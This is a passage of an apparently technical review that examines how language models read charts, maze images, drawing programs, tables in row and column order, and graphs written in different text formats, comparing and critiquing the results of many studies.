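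On 1,077 chart questions, five small open models extracted the facts correctly 75.5–90.3% of the time and solved 86.8–99.5% of the questions when given correct facts, but answered only 58.0–66.6% correctly from the picture. Composition failures made up 40.2–75.6% of each model's wrong answers. Passing a model's extracted facts to a second call to the same model raised accuracy by 11.6–25.0 points.

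This second call closely resembles the two-stage method, in which a model's own descriptions raised scores by 11 to 12.5 points. Some of that gain could have come from splitting the task rather than from better reading, so the higher scores don't by themselves prove that the models couldn't see the pictures properly before. Misreading was still part of the problem, because the raters found false statements about the pictures in the models' reasoning.

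Composition failures may also explain why GPT-4o could usually locate the corners of shapes in Wu and colleagues' text grids but solved few of the puzzles. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) likewise distinguishes perceptual failures, where the model misses the relevant evidence, from process failures, where it has the evidence but doesn't use it.

These failures may be less common in models that write out their reasoning. The models mostly gave short answers to the chart questions. On a second set of harder questions, one of the models, Qwen3.5, wrote brief calculations before some of its answers. It had no composition failures on arithmetic and lookup, but it still failed 76% of the ranking questions for which it could do the extraction and the solving separately.

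Training the models to write the facts before the answer repaired at least 90% of composition failures. Some of this repair came from the training itself, because training on answers alone repaired between 58.5% and 88.9%. The models also wrote at least one false fact before 2.7–6.3% of their correct answers to chart questions.

### Mazes as pictures and as text

In a study of mazes, flattened text worked much better than pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves. The main set has 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 cells, some with no solution. The study began in March 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April.

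Two Claude models also received the correct maze as a text grid, with separate symbols for walls, open cells, traps, the start and the goal.

| Model | Solved from images | Solved from text grids |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The comparison for Sonnet isn't quite fair, because Sonnet could think before answering only when it had the text. But it solved just two mazes when it could also think about the images, so thinking time doesn't explain the gap. Opus had the same low thinking setting in both formats, and its failures fell from 69 with images to 10 with text grids, so poor reading of the images must have caused most of the 69.

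In the three examples the study describes, Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning shows that it counted two rows and two columns too many. It took a 5 by 5 maze for 7 by 7, an 8 by 8 maze for 10 by 10, and a 9 by 9 maze for 11 by 11. In the 9 by 9 maze, it then planned a route through cells that were walls.

In the study, Opus solved 90 mazes from flattened text, which suggests that flattening is not always what makes grids hard. The text grid also gave the model one correct symbol for every cell, so the model avoided most of the reading that a picture requires. The study doesn't show that every text layout would work equally well. Testing that would require comparing the same maze in several text formats.

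Rodríguez Salgado argues that GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem and could read mazes but not plan. With thinking switched off, it solved all eight empty or nearly empty mazes but only one of 15 in which a quarter of the cells were walls. This is limited evidence that it could read the mazes, because a model can solve an empty maze without locating many walls. A better test would be to give GPT-5.4 the text grids with thinking switched off, but the study doesn't report one.

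Allowing GPT-5.4 a little thinking raised its score from 12 to 85 out of 100. This doesn't separate reading from reasoning either, because the models used their thinking both to read the picture and to plan. They typically wrote the picture out as a grid of text and then tried one route after another. When Rodríguez Salgado told Sonnet not to write out a grid, it wrote one anyway. For these models, reading the picture is partly a written reasoning task, so limiting their thinking restricts reading as well as planning.

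The same problem arises with the largest mazes. GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten 20 by 20 mazes, and it ran out of its 8,192 output tokens on two of them. Long searches could have used up the limit, but the model also had to read 400 cells correctly before it could search.

### Drawing instructions instead of pictures

A short program generated every drawing in Bongard-LOGO, so text can replace the pictures entirely. In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave language models these programs instead of the drawings. For example, `line_normal_0.300-0.875` means draw a plain line 0.3 units long, then turn left 135 degrees. Each problem has six drawings that fit a concept, six that don't, and one to classify, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

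| Input | Free-form shapes | Basic shapes | Human-designed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Programs, average of 12 models | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Programs and the stated concept, same 12 models | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Image baseline, average of four other models' scores | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Programs and an image of the new drawing, same four models | 62.4% | 55.3% | 58.2% |

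Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the models can reason about these shapes but represent the pictures poorly. The best result supports this conclusion, since Phi-4-Reasoning, a fairly small model, correctly classified 96.2% of the free-form shapes from programs.

But the averages come from different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the images, while most of the 12 models that received programs were different ones. The four models in the last two rows could take both kinds of input, and programs with one image gave them no clear advantage over the image baseline. This suggests that much of the apparent gain could come from the choice of models.

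The free-form problems may also be easier as programs because their concepts are sequences of strokes, so a model can compare the commands without working out what the shape looks like. When the researchers shuffled the strokes in the drawing to be classified, accuracy on free-form shapes fell from 78.1% to 58.0%. They take this as a sign that the models use the structure of the program. That seems right, but accuracy would also fall if the models were matching one sequence of commands to another.

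Models classified only 61.0% of the human-designed shapes correctly when given error-free programs, and telling them the concept made almost no difference. Since they no longer had to read a picture or discover the rule, those tasks can't be the main remaining obstacle. But they still had to work out from a list of lines and turns whether the finished shape fitted the concept. A person can often see at a glance whether a shape is symmetrical, but a model has to calculate it from the program, so the programs may have introduced a new reading problem even though they removed the need to read a picture.

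The stated concepts themselves may not have helped much. One concept for the basic shapes is "unbalanced trapezoid right_triangle AND uneven band four arcs", which many people would struggle to apply even while looking at the picture.

### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paired formats: same content, written differently | The format affects the score | Whether the model had trouble reading, writing its answer or reasoning in that format |
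| Supplying the correct state: someone else does the reading | How well the model solves the task from correct facts | Whether those facts give away part of the solution, or help only by splitting the task |
| Tracing wrong answers to a step | Where the first visible mistake occurs | Whether the model would have failed later anyway, and whether its account is faithful |
| Scaling size alone: same rule, larger grid | Size affects the score even when the rule doesn't change | Whether the cause is reading, a longer answer, more steps or an unfamiliar size |

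Short answers make the first and last tests more informative, because they largely rule out writing errors. When the input is a table, a wrong answer that matches the value in the next column is also clearer evidence of a reading error than a wrong total is.

Tracing requires repeated runs because a model's explanation can change between runs. Beger and colleagues gave models the same 48 text puzzles three times. The models' overall scores were stable, but their stated rules received the same rating in all three runs for only 54–56% of the puzzles the researchers could compare. A label based on one run may therefore not apply to the model's other runs.

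Testing one rule on many grids can help distinguish a model that hasn't found the rule from one that occasionally slips in applying it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate ten test grids for each of 1,600 puzzles, and gave the grids to models as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24% of the puzzles.

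If Qwen3.5-27B either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or didn't know it at all, the share of grids it got right and the share of puzzles it solved completely would both be 63.5%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between the two. On the puzzles it didn't solve completely, it got about half of the grids right on average. It may have misread some grids, made slips in its answers, or used a rule that worked only for certain inputs. Asking for the rule along with each grid would help rule out the last possibility.

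For flattened grids, the most useful design would combine these tests on the same puzzles, as StateLens does for charts. A model would first answer short questions about which cells belong together, then solve the puzzle from a correct list of coordinates that leaves out any grouping into objects, and finally solve it from the digits alone. Repeating all three tests in a second text format and at a larger size would show which ability changes with the layout.

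## Tables: how row order and column order change the answer

If no value in a table occurs twice, a wrong answer that matches another cell shows which cell the model used by mistake. Ma and colleagues used this to find out what small language models lose when they read the same table row by row and column by column.

### One table in two orders

The task is a simple lookup. The question names a value in one column, which identifies a row, and asks for the value in another column of that row. The researchers used random strings and six-digit numbers, but with readable words a small table looks roughly like this in the two formats:

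```
Row order                Column order

Tree Height Age Plot     Tree: Oak Elm Ash
Oak 21 140 7             Height: 21 18 25
Elm 18 95 3              Age: 140 95 60
Ash 25 60 9              Plot: 7 3 9
```

As with the fruit table earlier, each order keeps a value close to only one of its labels. The elm's age, 95, is on the same line as "Elm" in row order and on the same line as "Age" in column order.

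Each table in the experiment had 256 cells, in one of five shapes that ranged from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Wide tables were therefore no bigger than tall ones. The researchers made 300 tables of each shape and asked the same question about each table in both orders. They tested two models with 3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family, one of them specialised in code, and Microsoft's slightly larger Phi-3.5 Mini. The figures below are the lead of column order over row order, in percentage points:

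| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

The models did far better with row order on tall tables and with column order on wide ones. On square tables, neither Qwen model did clearly better with either order, but Phi did better with column order.

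With tables written row by row, Qwen Coder's accuracy fell from 49.0% on the tallest tables to 2.7% on the widest. With the same tables written column by column, it rose from 6.7% to 42.0%, so width alone didn't cause the fall. Even with the better order for each shape, the model was wrong more than half the time on a task that only requires finding one cell.

The two formats also place the headers differently. The row version lists them once, at the top, while the column version puts each header beside its values. In a separate experiment with 16 table shapes, Ma and colleagues also tried column order with all the headers at the top. Accuracy across all shapes was 6.0%, compared with 36.4% for column order with each header beside its values and 34.0% for row order. So column order helped on wide tables only because it kept the headers close to their values.

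### Right row, wrong column

The researchers then traced each answer to its cell. These are the results for Qwen Coder on the shape that suited each format least, with the figures for a model that picks cells at random:

| Table and order | Right row | Right column | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 64, row order | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 4 × 64, random cell | 25% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 64 × 4, column order | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |
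| 64 × 4, random cell | 1.6% | 25% | 0.4% |

When a wide table was written in row order, Qwen Coder usually found the right row but then chose the column almost at random. Only about 4% of its answers from the right row also came from the right column. In column order it made the opposite mistake, finding the right column but missing the row. A generally confused model would have scored close to the random figures for both rows and columns. Ma and colleagues call this pattern relational locality, because each format keeps either rows or columns together in the text, and the model has to work out the other from positions.

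A model may find the right row without understanding the table. In row order, a model that found "Elm" and copied any number near it would usually pick one from the right row. In column order, a model that found "Age" and copied any number after it would pick one from the right column. The errors would fit this kind of copying as well as they would fit a real understanding of rows or columns. Under either explanation, the model failed to line up values that were far apart, and the researchers don't claim to know the mechanism.

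Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about the mechanism in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. They measured attention inside 16 open models while the models answered questions about tables. Attention spread over the whole table in the early layers and narrowed to a few cells in the middle layers. On 200 lookup questions, the researchers checked whether the right cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers. It was missing in 52.8% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 74.4% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, so many of the errors began with a failure to find the cell. Even when the right cell was among the 20, the models answered wrongly about a third of the time.

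### Scattered groups without a table

To see whether the effect depends on tables, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen Coder lists of labelled values from four groups. Each pair of groups had exactly one value in common, and the model had to name the value that two given groups shared. Here is the idea with two groups:

```
Grouped       Red=fox | Red=lamp | Blue=fox | Blue=coin
Interleaved   Red=lamp | Blue=fox | Red=fox | Blue=coin
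```

With 8 values per group, accuracy fell from 36% when each group was listed together to 24% when the groups were fully mixed. With 16 values per group, it fell from 33% to 11%. Four groups make six pairs, so a model that named any value that appeared twice would be right about 17% of the time. Since 11% is below that, the model must often have failed to identify which values were repeated.

Each value in these lists is next to its label, so the model never has to count positions to find the value's group. Accuracy still fell when related items were scattered. This supports relational locality more broadly than the tables do, though only one model was tested this way.

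All of these results come from small models that answered in at most ten tokens, without written reasoning. The tables also had random headers and six-digit numbers, which made them harder than ordinary tables. In an ordinary table, a model can often tell from a value's meaning which column it belongs to, because "Chile" can't be a price. These tables removed most of that help, so the gap between the two orders is probably smaller in ordinary ones.

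### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Researchers had known since 2023 that the format of a table matters. *GPT4Table* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), better known by its later title *Table Meets LLM*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven basic skills, including looking up a cell, listing a row or column, and giving the table's size. It used Wikipedia tables in five formats. GPT-3.5 answered questions about all the tables, and GPT-4 about a sample of 300 per skill.

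| Format | List a column, GPT-3.5 | List a column, GPT-4 | List a row, GPT-3.5 | List a row, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with separators | 60.7% | 66.3% | 31.0% | 48.7% |
| Markdown | 35.3% | 60.1% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| JSON | 54.3% | 64.3% | 29.0% | 48.3% |
| XML | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.0% | 50.3% |
| HTML | 63.3% | 69.3% | 42.0% | 50.2% |

The gap between the best and worst formats for listing a column shrank from 28 points for GPT-3.5 to 9 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's scores are lower than they would have been on ordinary questions because the researchers removed any question it always got right.

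GPT-4 was better at listing columns than rows in every format. The questions identified a column by its name and a row by its number, so the model could look for a column's name but had to count lines to find the twelfth row. Without this difference, the result would seem to contradict relational locality, since these formats usually keep a row together and split up a column.

Other details of the prompt mattered more than the format did. When Sui and colleagues removed the single worked example from the HTML prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy at looking up a cell fell from 44.0% to 9.3%. On four established sets of questions about tables, the format changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) cites this work for its estimate that formats can change scores on common benchmarks by up to 5%, so that estimate describes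 a model from 2022.

### Seven formats and 52 models

If awkward formats stop hurting stronger models, these gaps should keep shrinking. *LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 52 models, using 850 questions with tables written in seven formats and at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Average score | Best minus worst format, in points | Gap as a share of the average |
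|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4 | 6.3 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1 | 13.3 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 12.1 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 8.7 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 6.7 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.2 | 1.6 | 3% |

The researchers conclude that larger models depend less on format, but they base this on each gap divided by the model's average score. In points, Phi-4-mini had about the same gap as DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. A weak model scores too low to lose many points, so we can't tell from either measure whether larger models depend less on format. Gemini's tiny gap shows that some models handled all seven formats about equally well as early as 2025.

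Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its average score fell from 43.5 to 36.3 and its gap between formats grew from 4.8 to 8.0 points. In the strongest models, table length lowered scores more than format did. GPT-4o's score fell from 78.6 on the shortest tables to 54.9 on the longest.

JSON was the worst format for four of the six models above. The order of the data may be partly responsible. The researchers created several formats with Pandas, a Python library whose JSON function writes a table column by column by default. If they kept this default, the JSON tables presented the data in a different order from the other formats, so JSON's brackets and commas wouldn't be the only cause of the lower scores.

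### Reasoning models on real tables

Xing, He and colleagues (2025) tested stronger reasoning models on *MMTU*, a benchmark of 28,136 questions on 25 tasks that data professionals do. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and DeepSeek-R1 57.9%. Switching between Markdown, CSV and JSON made little difference for either model, but HTML still lowered scores.

Two models that answer without long reasoning, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, did best with JSON. Xing and colleagues think this is because JSON makes it easier to see which column a value belongs to. JSON often repeats the column name beside every value and keeps each row together, which puts each value close to both its column name and the other values in its row.

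But the reasoning models still depended on how a table was arranged. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't normally change what a table means, yet it lowered the scores of all four models. Shuffling columns did more harm than shuffling rows, even though the researchers left the first three columns in place. In a separate test, GPT-4o was much worse at retrieving single cells from large tables when the cell was in a column further to the right. One would expect these failures when a table is written out row by row, because a model can lose track of which column it is in. In one example, a model mistook the sixth column of a table for the fifth.

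The researchers also sorted a sample of the errors by cause. They attributed 38% to table understanding, 28% to reasoning and coding, 18% to missing or false knowledge, and the rest to other causes. The 38% includes more than misreading. In one example, a model identified the right person but filled the gap with "D. H. McFadden" in a column that used full names.

Xing and colleagues report that reasoning models did better partly because they split large tables into smaller ones with only the relevant rows and columns. This would reduce the problem that Ma and colleagues found, since a model has little to count in a table with four columns. But none of these studies gave a reasoning model the same wide table in both row order and column order, so nobody knows how much of the original gap remains. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

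### Merged cells and nested headers

Real tables often have a heading that covers several columns, such as "Revenue" above "Q1" and "Q2". HTML and LaTeX can mark this, but Markdown has no way to do so and must leave a cell blank or repeat the heading. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, designed an extension of Markdown that adds the missing marks:

```
Markdown              LTEM

| Revenue |    |      | Revenue | << |
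| Q1      | Q2 |      | Q1      | Q2 |
```

The `<<` means the cell belongs to the one on its left. If models did poorly because flattened text hides a table's structure, these marks should help most on tables with merged cells.

The text format used for a table made almost no difference to the average score, with one exception. One study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two other large models on 1,089 artificial tables. The average score was between 80.8% and 81.3% in five of the six formats, including Markdown and CSV, which can't show merged cells. Markdown came within half a point of LTEM at every level of complexity. Only LaTeX did worse, at 77.7%, and most of that gap came from one model, Qwen3-235B.

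The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The artificial tables with nested headers averaged only about nine rows and seven columns, and the researchers kept only questions that two small models had also answered correctly. Like a person, these models seem to have often been able to guess from a blank cell beside "Revenue" that the heading covers both columns.

On 515 real tables with nested headers from the HiTab benchmark, scores ranged from 26.6% with CSV to 29.5% with HTML. LaTeX moved from last place to second, so the ranking of formats doesn't carry over between sets of tables. The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers, the models scored between 50% and 53%.

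For large models and small tables, the exact notation seems to matter little. But *CompTab* (2026) tested 38 models on irregular tables, with problems such as merged cells, missing values and transposition, and reports clear limitations.

### A separate input for the table's structure

Another approach gives the model the table's structure directly. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces TAMO, a system that passes a table to a language model both as ordinary text and as a vector. To produce the vector, a second neural network treats each cell as a point and each row or column as a set of points, then condenses this structure. Sets have no order, so shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change them.

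To test the system, the researchers created StructQA, a set of 7,500 simple questions about 500 tables, such as which value is in a given row and column. They also shuffled the rows and columns and checked whether the models' answers stayed the same. Except for GPT-4, the text-only models they compared gave consistent answers less than 40% of the time.

| Model | Score on StructQA |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained on the task | 8.6% |
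| Llama 2 7B, trained on the task with text only | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the task with TAMO | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% |

After training on similar questions, a small model beat two much stronger models even when it read the tables only as text. That training added 54 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty is lack of practice, as it was for Nishat and colleagues' small models on large ARC grids. TAMO's structural input added another 9 points, which is evidence that text leaves something out, or at least makes it harder to learn.

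The consistency figures are harder to interpret because several types of question identify a row by its number. Shuffling the rows changes the right answer to these questions unless each row keeps its number as a label. The direct scores don't have this problem, and they show that even a reasoning model from early 2025 made many mistakes in basic lookups.

### Querying the table with code

Someone who only wants the right answer can avoid most of these difficulties by not asking the model to read the table. Software loads the table into a database and shows the model the column names, usually with a few sample values. The model then writes a query, for example in the database language SQL:

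```
SELECT Age FROM trees WHERE Tree = 'Elm';
```

The database finds the cell by name, so it doesn't matter whether the table is tall or wide. Ma and colleagues recommend this method for exact lookups.

How well it works depends on how tidy the table is. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) compares two versions of the same tables. One has clean columns, and the other replaces several columns with a single column of sentences, such as "The elm is 95 years old and stands in plot 3."

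| Method | Clean columns | Sentences in cells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the table | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the table | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| A language model writes SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Weaver, which combines SQL and reading | 62.2% | 57.7% |

When the data was in clean columns, SQL did far better than models reading the table, especially on tables of 100 rows or more, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 28.9%. When the data was written as sentences, SQL lost 30 points because the database no longer had an "Age" column to search. The models that read the table lost very little, perhaps partly because a sentence puts each value beside the words that explain it, so the model doesn't have to match values with distant headers.

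When a model answers by writing SQL, its score measures whether it understood the question, chose the right columns and wrote a correct query. The score is almost no evidence of whether the model could have found the values in the text. SQL's lead over reading reflects more than reading errors, because many of the questions also require filtering, counting or adding up values, which a database does without mistakes.

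Models can also score lower when they query a table with SQL than when they read it. On 100 questions from *LongTableBench*, Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7 when it read the tables and 30.2 when it used SQL. Many of the benchmark's questions depend on what a cell means and not just on its exact content. In one task, the researchers rewrote 70% of the numbers as Roman numerals, English words or scientific notation. A query for 14 will miss a cell that contains "XIV" unless the model has seen enough of the table to include both forms in the query.

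## Graphs and mazes written as text

Shuffling a table's rows usually doesn't change its meaning, but the headings still matter. In a graph, neither the order of the edges nor the names of the nodes carry meaning. The five-node graph shown earlier has 3,840 possible edge lists, or 230,400 if the five letters can also be swapped among the nodes. All of these texts describe the same shape, a loop of four nodes with a fifth attached, so a model that understands the graph should count the same number of edges in every version. If a question names a node, that name has to change along with the graph, and the answer should change only in the node names it contains.

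Graph neural networks, which take a graph directly as input, guarantee this by design. Let A be the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Let P be a matrix that renumbers the nodes. For any question about the whole graph, such a network f satisfies

f(PAPᵀ) = f(A).

A language model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer when a graph is written in a different order or its nodes are renamed, so it has to learn to ignore these changes. If they alter its answer, it must have relied on something other than the graph. But consistent answers don't prove that it understands the graph, because a model that always answers "yes" is also consistent.

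### Nine ways to describe the same graph

*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) was the first systematic test of graph formats. The researchers described random graphs in nine ways to PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, and asked simple questions, such as how many edges a graph had or which nodes were connected to a given one. The gap between the best and worst format ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the question and the prompt.

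When PaLM was asked how many connections a node had, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 75.2% with the best text format and 13.4% with the worst, a gap of 61.8 points. Most of this gap seems to come from how the nodes were named. PaLM scored 66.8% and 75.2% with the two formats that numbered the nodes, and below 18% with each of the seven that used letters or people's names. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that numbers help when the answer is also a number.

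The two numbered formats give a better idea of how much layout matters:

```
Adjacency    (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3)

Incident     Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2.
             Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 3.
```

Without worked examples, PaLM listed a node's neighbours correctly 53.8% of the time when the text format put them all in one sentence, and 19.8% of the time when it did not. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in tables, where models did better when related values were placed together.

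PaLM also failed in ways that no change of format would have fixed. When asked whether a graph contained a loop, it was right for 91.7% of graphs in which every pair of nodes was connected, but for only 5.9% of simple chains, which have no loops. It evidently answered "yes" almost every time. When asked which nodes were *not* connected to a given node, it scored 0.5% or less. The text lists only the connections, so the model had to work out which ones were missing.

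### Changing names, order and syntax separately

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) varies the node names, the structure (such as an edge list or neighbour lists, and their order) and the syntax (such as plain text or JSON) of a graph's text, one at a time. Renaming nodes shouldn't make a question harder, but shuffling the edges can, because a solver then has to search the whole list to find one node's neighbours. A drop in score after shuffling is therefore weaker evidence of poor understanding than a drop after renaming.

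The researchers used 49 types of question with 100 graphs each. They tested two small Qwen models, versions of both that other researchers had fine-tuned on graph problems (called G1), and two larger general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. In the original format, fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.0% to 69.1%.

Some of that gain came from shortcuts. In one task, the model must pair up as many connected nodes as possible without using any node twice. The nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the original data, the first group always had the lowest numbers, so a model could find the groups without looking at the edges. When the researchers renamed the nodes at random, this pattern disappeared and G1's accuracy fell.

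Across all tasks, renaming lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's. But on questions with numerical answers, G1's answers varied less from one set of names to another. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mainly to G1 being right more often, since correct answers to the same question agree. They don't think G1 learned to ignore names in general.

Shuffling the edges had very different effects on different tasks:

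| Task | G1-7B, sorted | G1-7B, shuffled | gpt-oss-120B, sorted | gpt-oss-120B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 74.0% | 49.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Pairing two groups | 85.0% | 7.9% | 94.0% | 69.7% |
| Maximum flow | 12.0% | 9.1% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

G1's score on the pairing task may have collapsed because the model had relied on another shortcut. In the sorted lists, every edge began with its lower-numbered node, so the first node in each edge always belonged to the first group. Shuffling also swapped the two ends of some edges, which removed this clue. With neighbour lists, which keep each node's connections together even when shuffled, G1 still found 69.8% of shortest paths.

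The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust. The results for gpt-oss-120B support this on shortest paths but not on maximum flow, the task of finding how much can pass through a network from one node to another. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) describes language models as robust to reordered edges, but that seems to depend on the task, and its method still lists each node's edges together. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), changing only the order of the nodes moved a language model's accuracy on one task between 37.3% and 94.0%. A language model adapted to take in graph structure gave the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 cases.

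### How much the syntax matters

For the syntax test, Herbst and colleagues wrote every graph in four formats: plain text, JSON, and code for the NetworkX and PyG libraries. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of its accuracy on each task across the four formats, then averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Average standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.45 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.41 |
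| Qwen 7B | 5.86 |
| Qwen 3B | 5.98 |
| G1-3B | 9.69 |
| G1-7B | 10.51 |

Fine-tuning thus made the small models more sensitive to syntax, but most of G1's variation came from PyG alone, which changes more than punctuation:

```
Plain text   (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3)

PyG          [[1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3],
              [2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 2]]
```

PyG writes a graph's edges as two lists, with one end of each edge in the first list and the other end at the same position in the second. To read the fifth edge, a model has to match the fifth node in the first list to the fifth in the second, much as it has to match a value in a wide table to a distant heading. G1's trouble with PyG could therefore come from this layout as much as from unfamiliar code.

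The figure for gpt-oss-120B may be mostly noise. The model scored 88% with every syntax except PyG. With 100 graphs per task, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 3 points at that accuracy. Its scores also had less room to vary because they were close to 100% on many tasks.

*GRAIN* (2026) adds a training reward for consistency and tests models on identical graphs with different names and stories. Recognising that two texts describe the same graph is harder, though. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) reports that three models usually noticed when two graphs differed but often failed to recognise the same graph under new names. The paper concludes that its experiments can't show whether weak reasoning, the sequential input or habits from training caused these failures.

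### Facts written as graphs

Each edge in a knowledge graph represents a fact, such as that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on graphs of 200 facts about countries, written in five formats. Average accuracy was highest with JSON grouped by subject, at 0.42, and lowest with JSON-LD, a web format that adds long identifiers, at 0.34.

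JSON-LD also took about 13,500 tokens per graph, compared with 4,500 for JSON and 2,600 for a plain list of edges. Length may explain part of JSON-LD's low score, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking, because JSON scored higher than the much shorter edge list. The best format also varied by model, and Amazon's Nova Pro did best with JSON-LD even though that format had the lowest average score.

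The best format also depended on the question. JSON and YAML, which group facts by subject, did best on questions that required counting a country's relations. The plain list seemed better for finding the node with the most connections. Markowitz and colleagues point out that this node's name appears most often in such a list, so a model could find it by counting names without following any edges.

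### Mazes as lists and as drawings

A maze is a graph too, with a node for each cell and an edge wherever two neighbouring cells have no wall between them. It can therefore be written as a list of connections (an adjacency list) or drawn with characters. Here is a tiny maze of 2 by 2 cells in both formats:

```
List of connections        Character grid

(0,0) <--> (0,1)           #####
(1,0) <--> (1,1)           #S..#
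(0,1) <--> (1,1)           ###.#
                           #E..#
start (0,0), end (1,0)     #####
```

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared the two formats on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. These are the results for 7 by 7 mazes, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | List, no instruction | Grid, no instruction | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
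|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 16% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0% | 6% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 16% | 24% | 16% |

When Gemini reasoned step by step, it solved 40 of the 50 mazes written as lists but only 8 written as grids. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format and have no robust internal picture of space. GPT-5-mini, however, showed no consistent gap between the formats across the five maze sizes.

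With step-by-step reasoning, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on the smallest grids and between 10% and 14% on the largest, although their scores from lists differed widely. Because the grid scores are so similar, something in the grid test may have held every model back, possibly the way cells are numbered. In the small drawing above, the end of the maze is cell (1,0), but the letter E is in row 3, column 1 of the text. If the test used drawings like this, a model could find the right route and still be marked wrong for giving the positions of the characters instead of the cells.

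Mazes are commonly drawn as grids of characters. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026), for example, turns a maze of n by n cells into a board of 2n + 1 by 2n + 1 characters, so a 7 by 7 maze would fill 225 positions.

The scoring also counted an answer only if it matched the stored route exactly, even though the mazes contained loops and so could have more than one valid route. This rule applied to both formats, so it can't explain the gap by itself.

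Newer models can do much better with text grids. In the study that used maze images, Rodríguez Salgado found that models first copied each maze into a text grid. The accurate ones then found their routes by searching a correct copy. The models answered with a list of moves, which avoids the problem of numbering cells. Character grids are therefore not too hard for language models in general, though the two studies differ in too many ways to show why the newer models did better.

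### What an adjacency list has already done

The list and the grid contain the same maze, since a short program can turn either into the other. But the grid requires more work from the model. With the list, a model at (0,1) can search the text for other entries that contain "(0,1)". With the grid, it first has to find the characters above, below and to either side, then check which of them are walls. The list makes this step unnecessary because it already shows which cells connect.

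The list doesn't give the route, however. Without an instruction to reason, Gemini solved only 6% of the 7 by 7 mazes from lists, fewer than from grids. The list also scatters a cell's connections, which surround the cell in a drawing. The step that the list removes is mechanical and the same for every cell, so it seems fair to call it reading. If so, and if the numbering of cells didn't cause Gemini's gap, much of the gap reflects trouble reading the grid and is weak evidence about the model's ability to plan.

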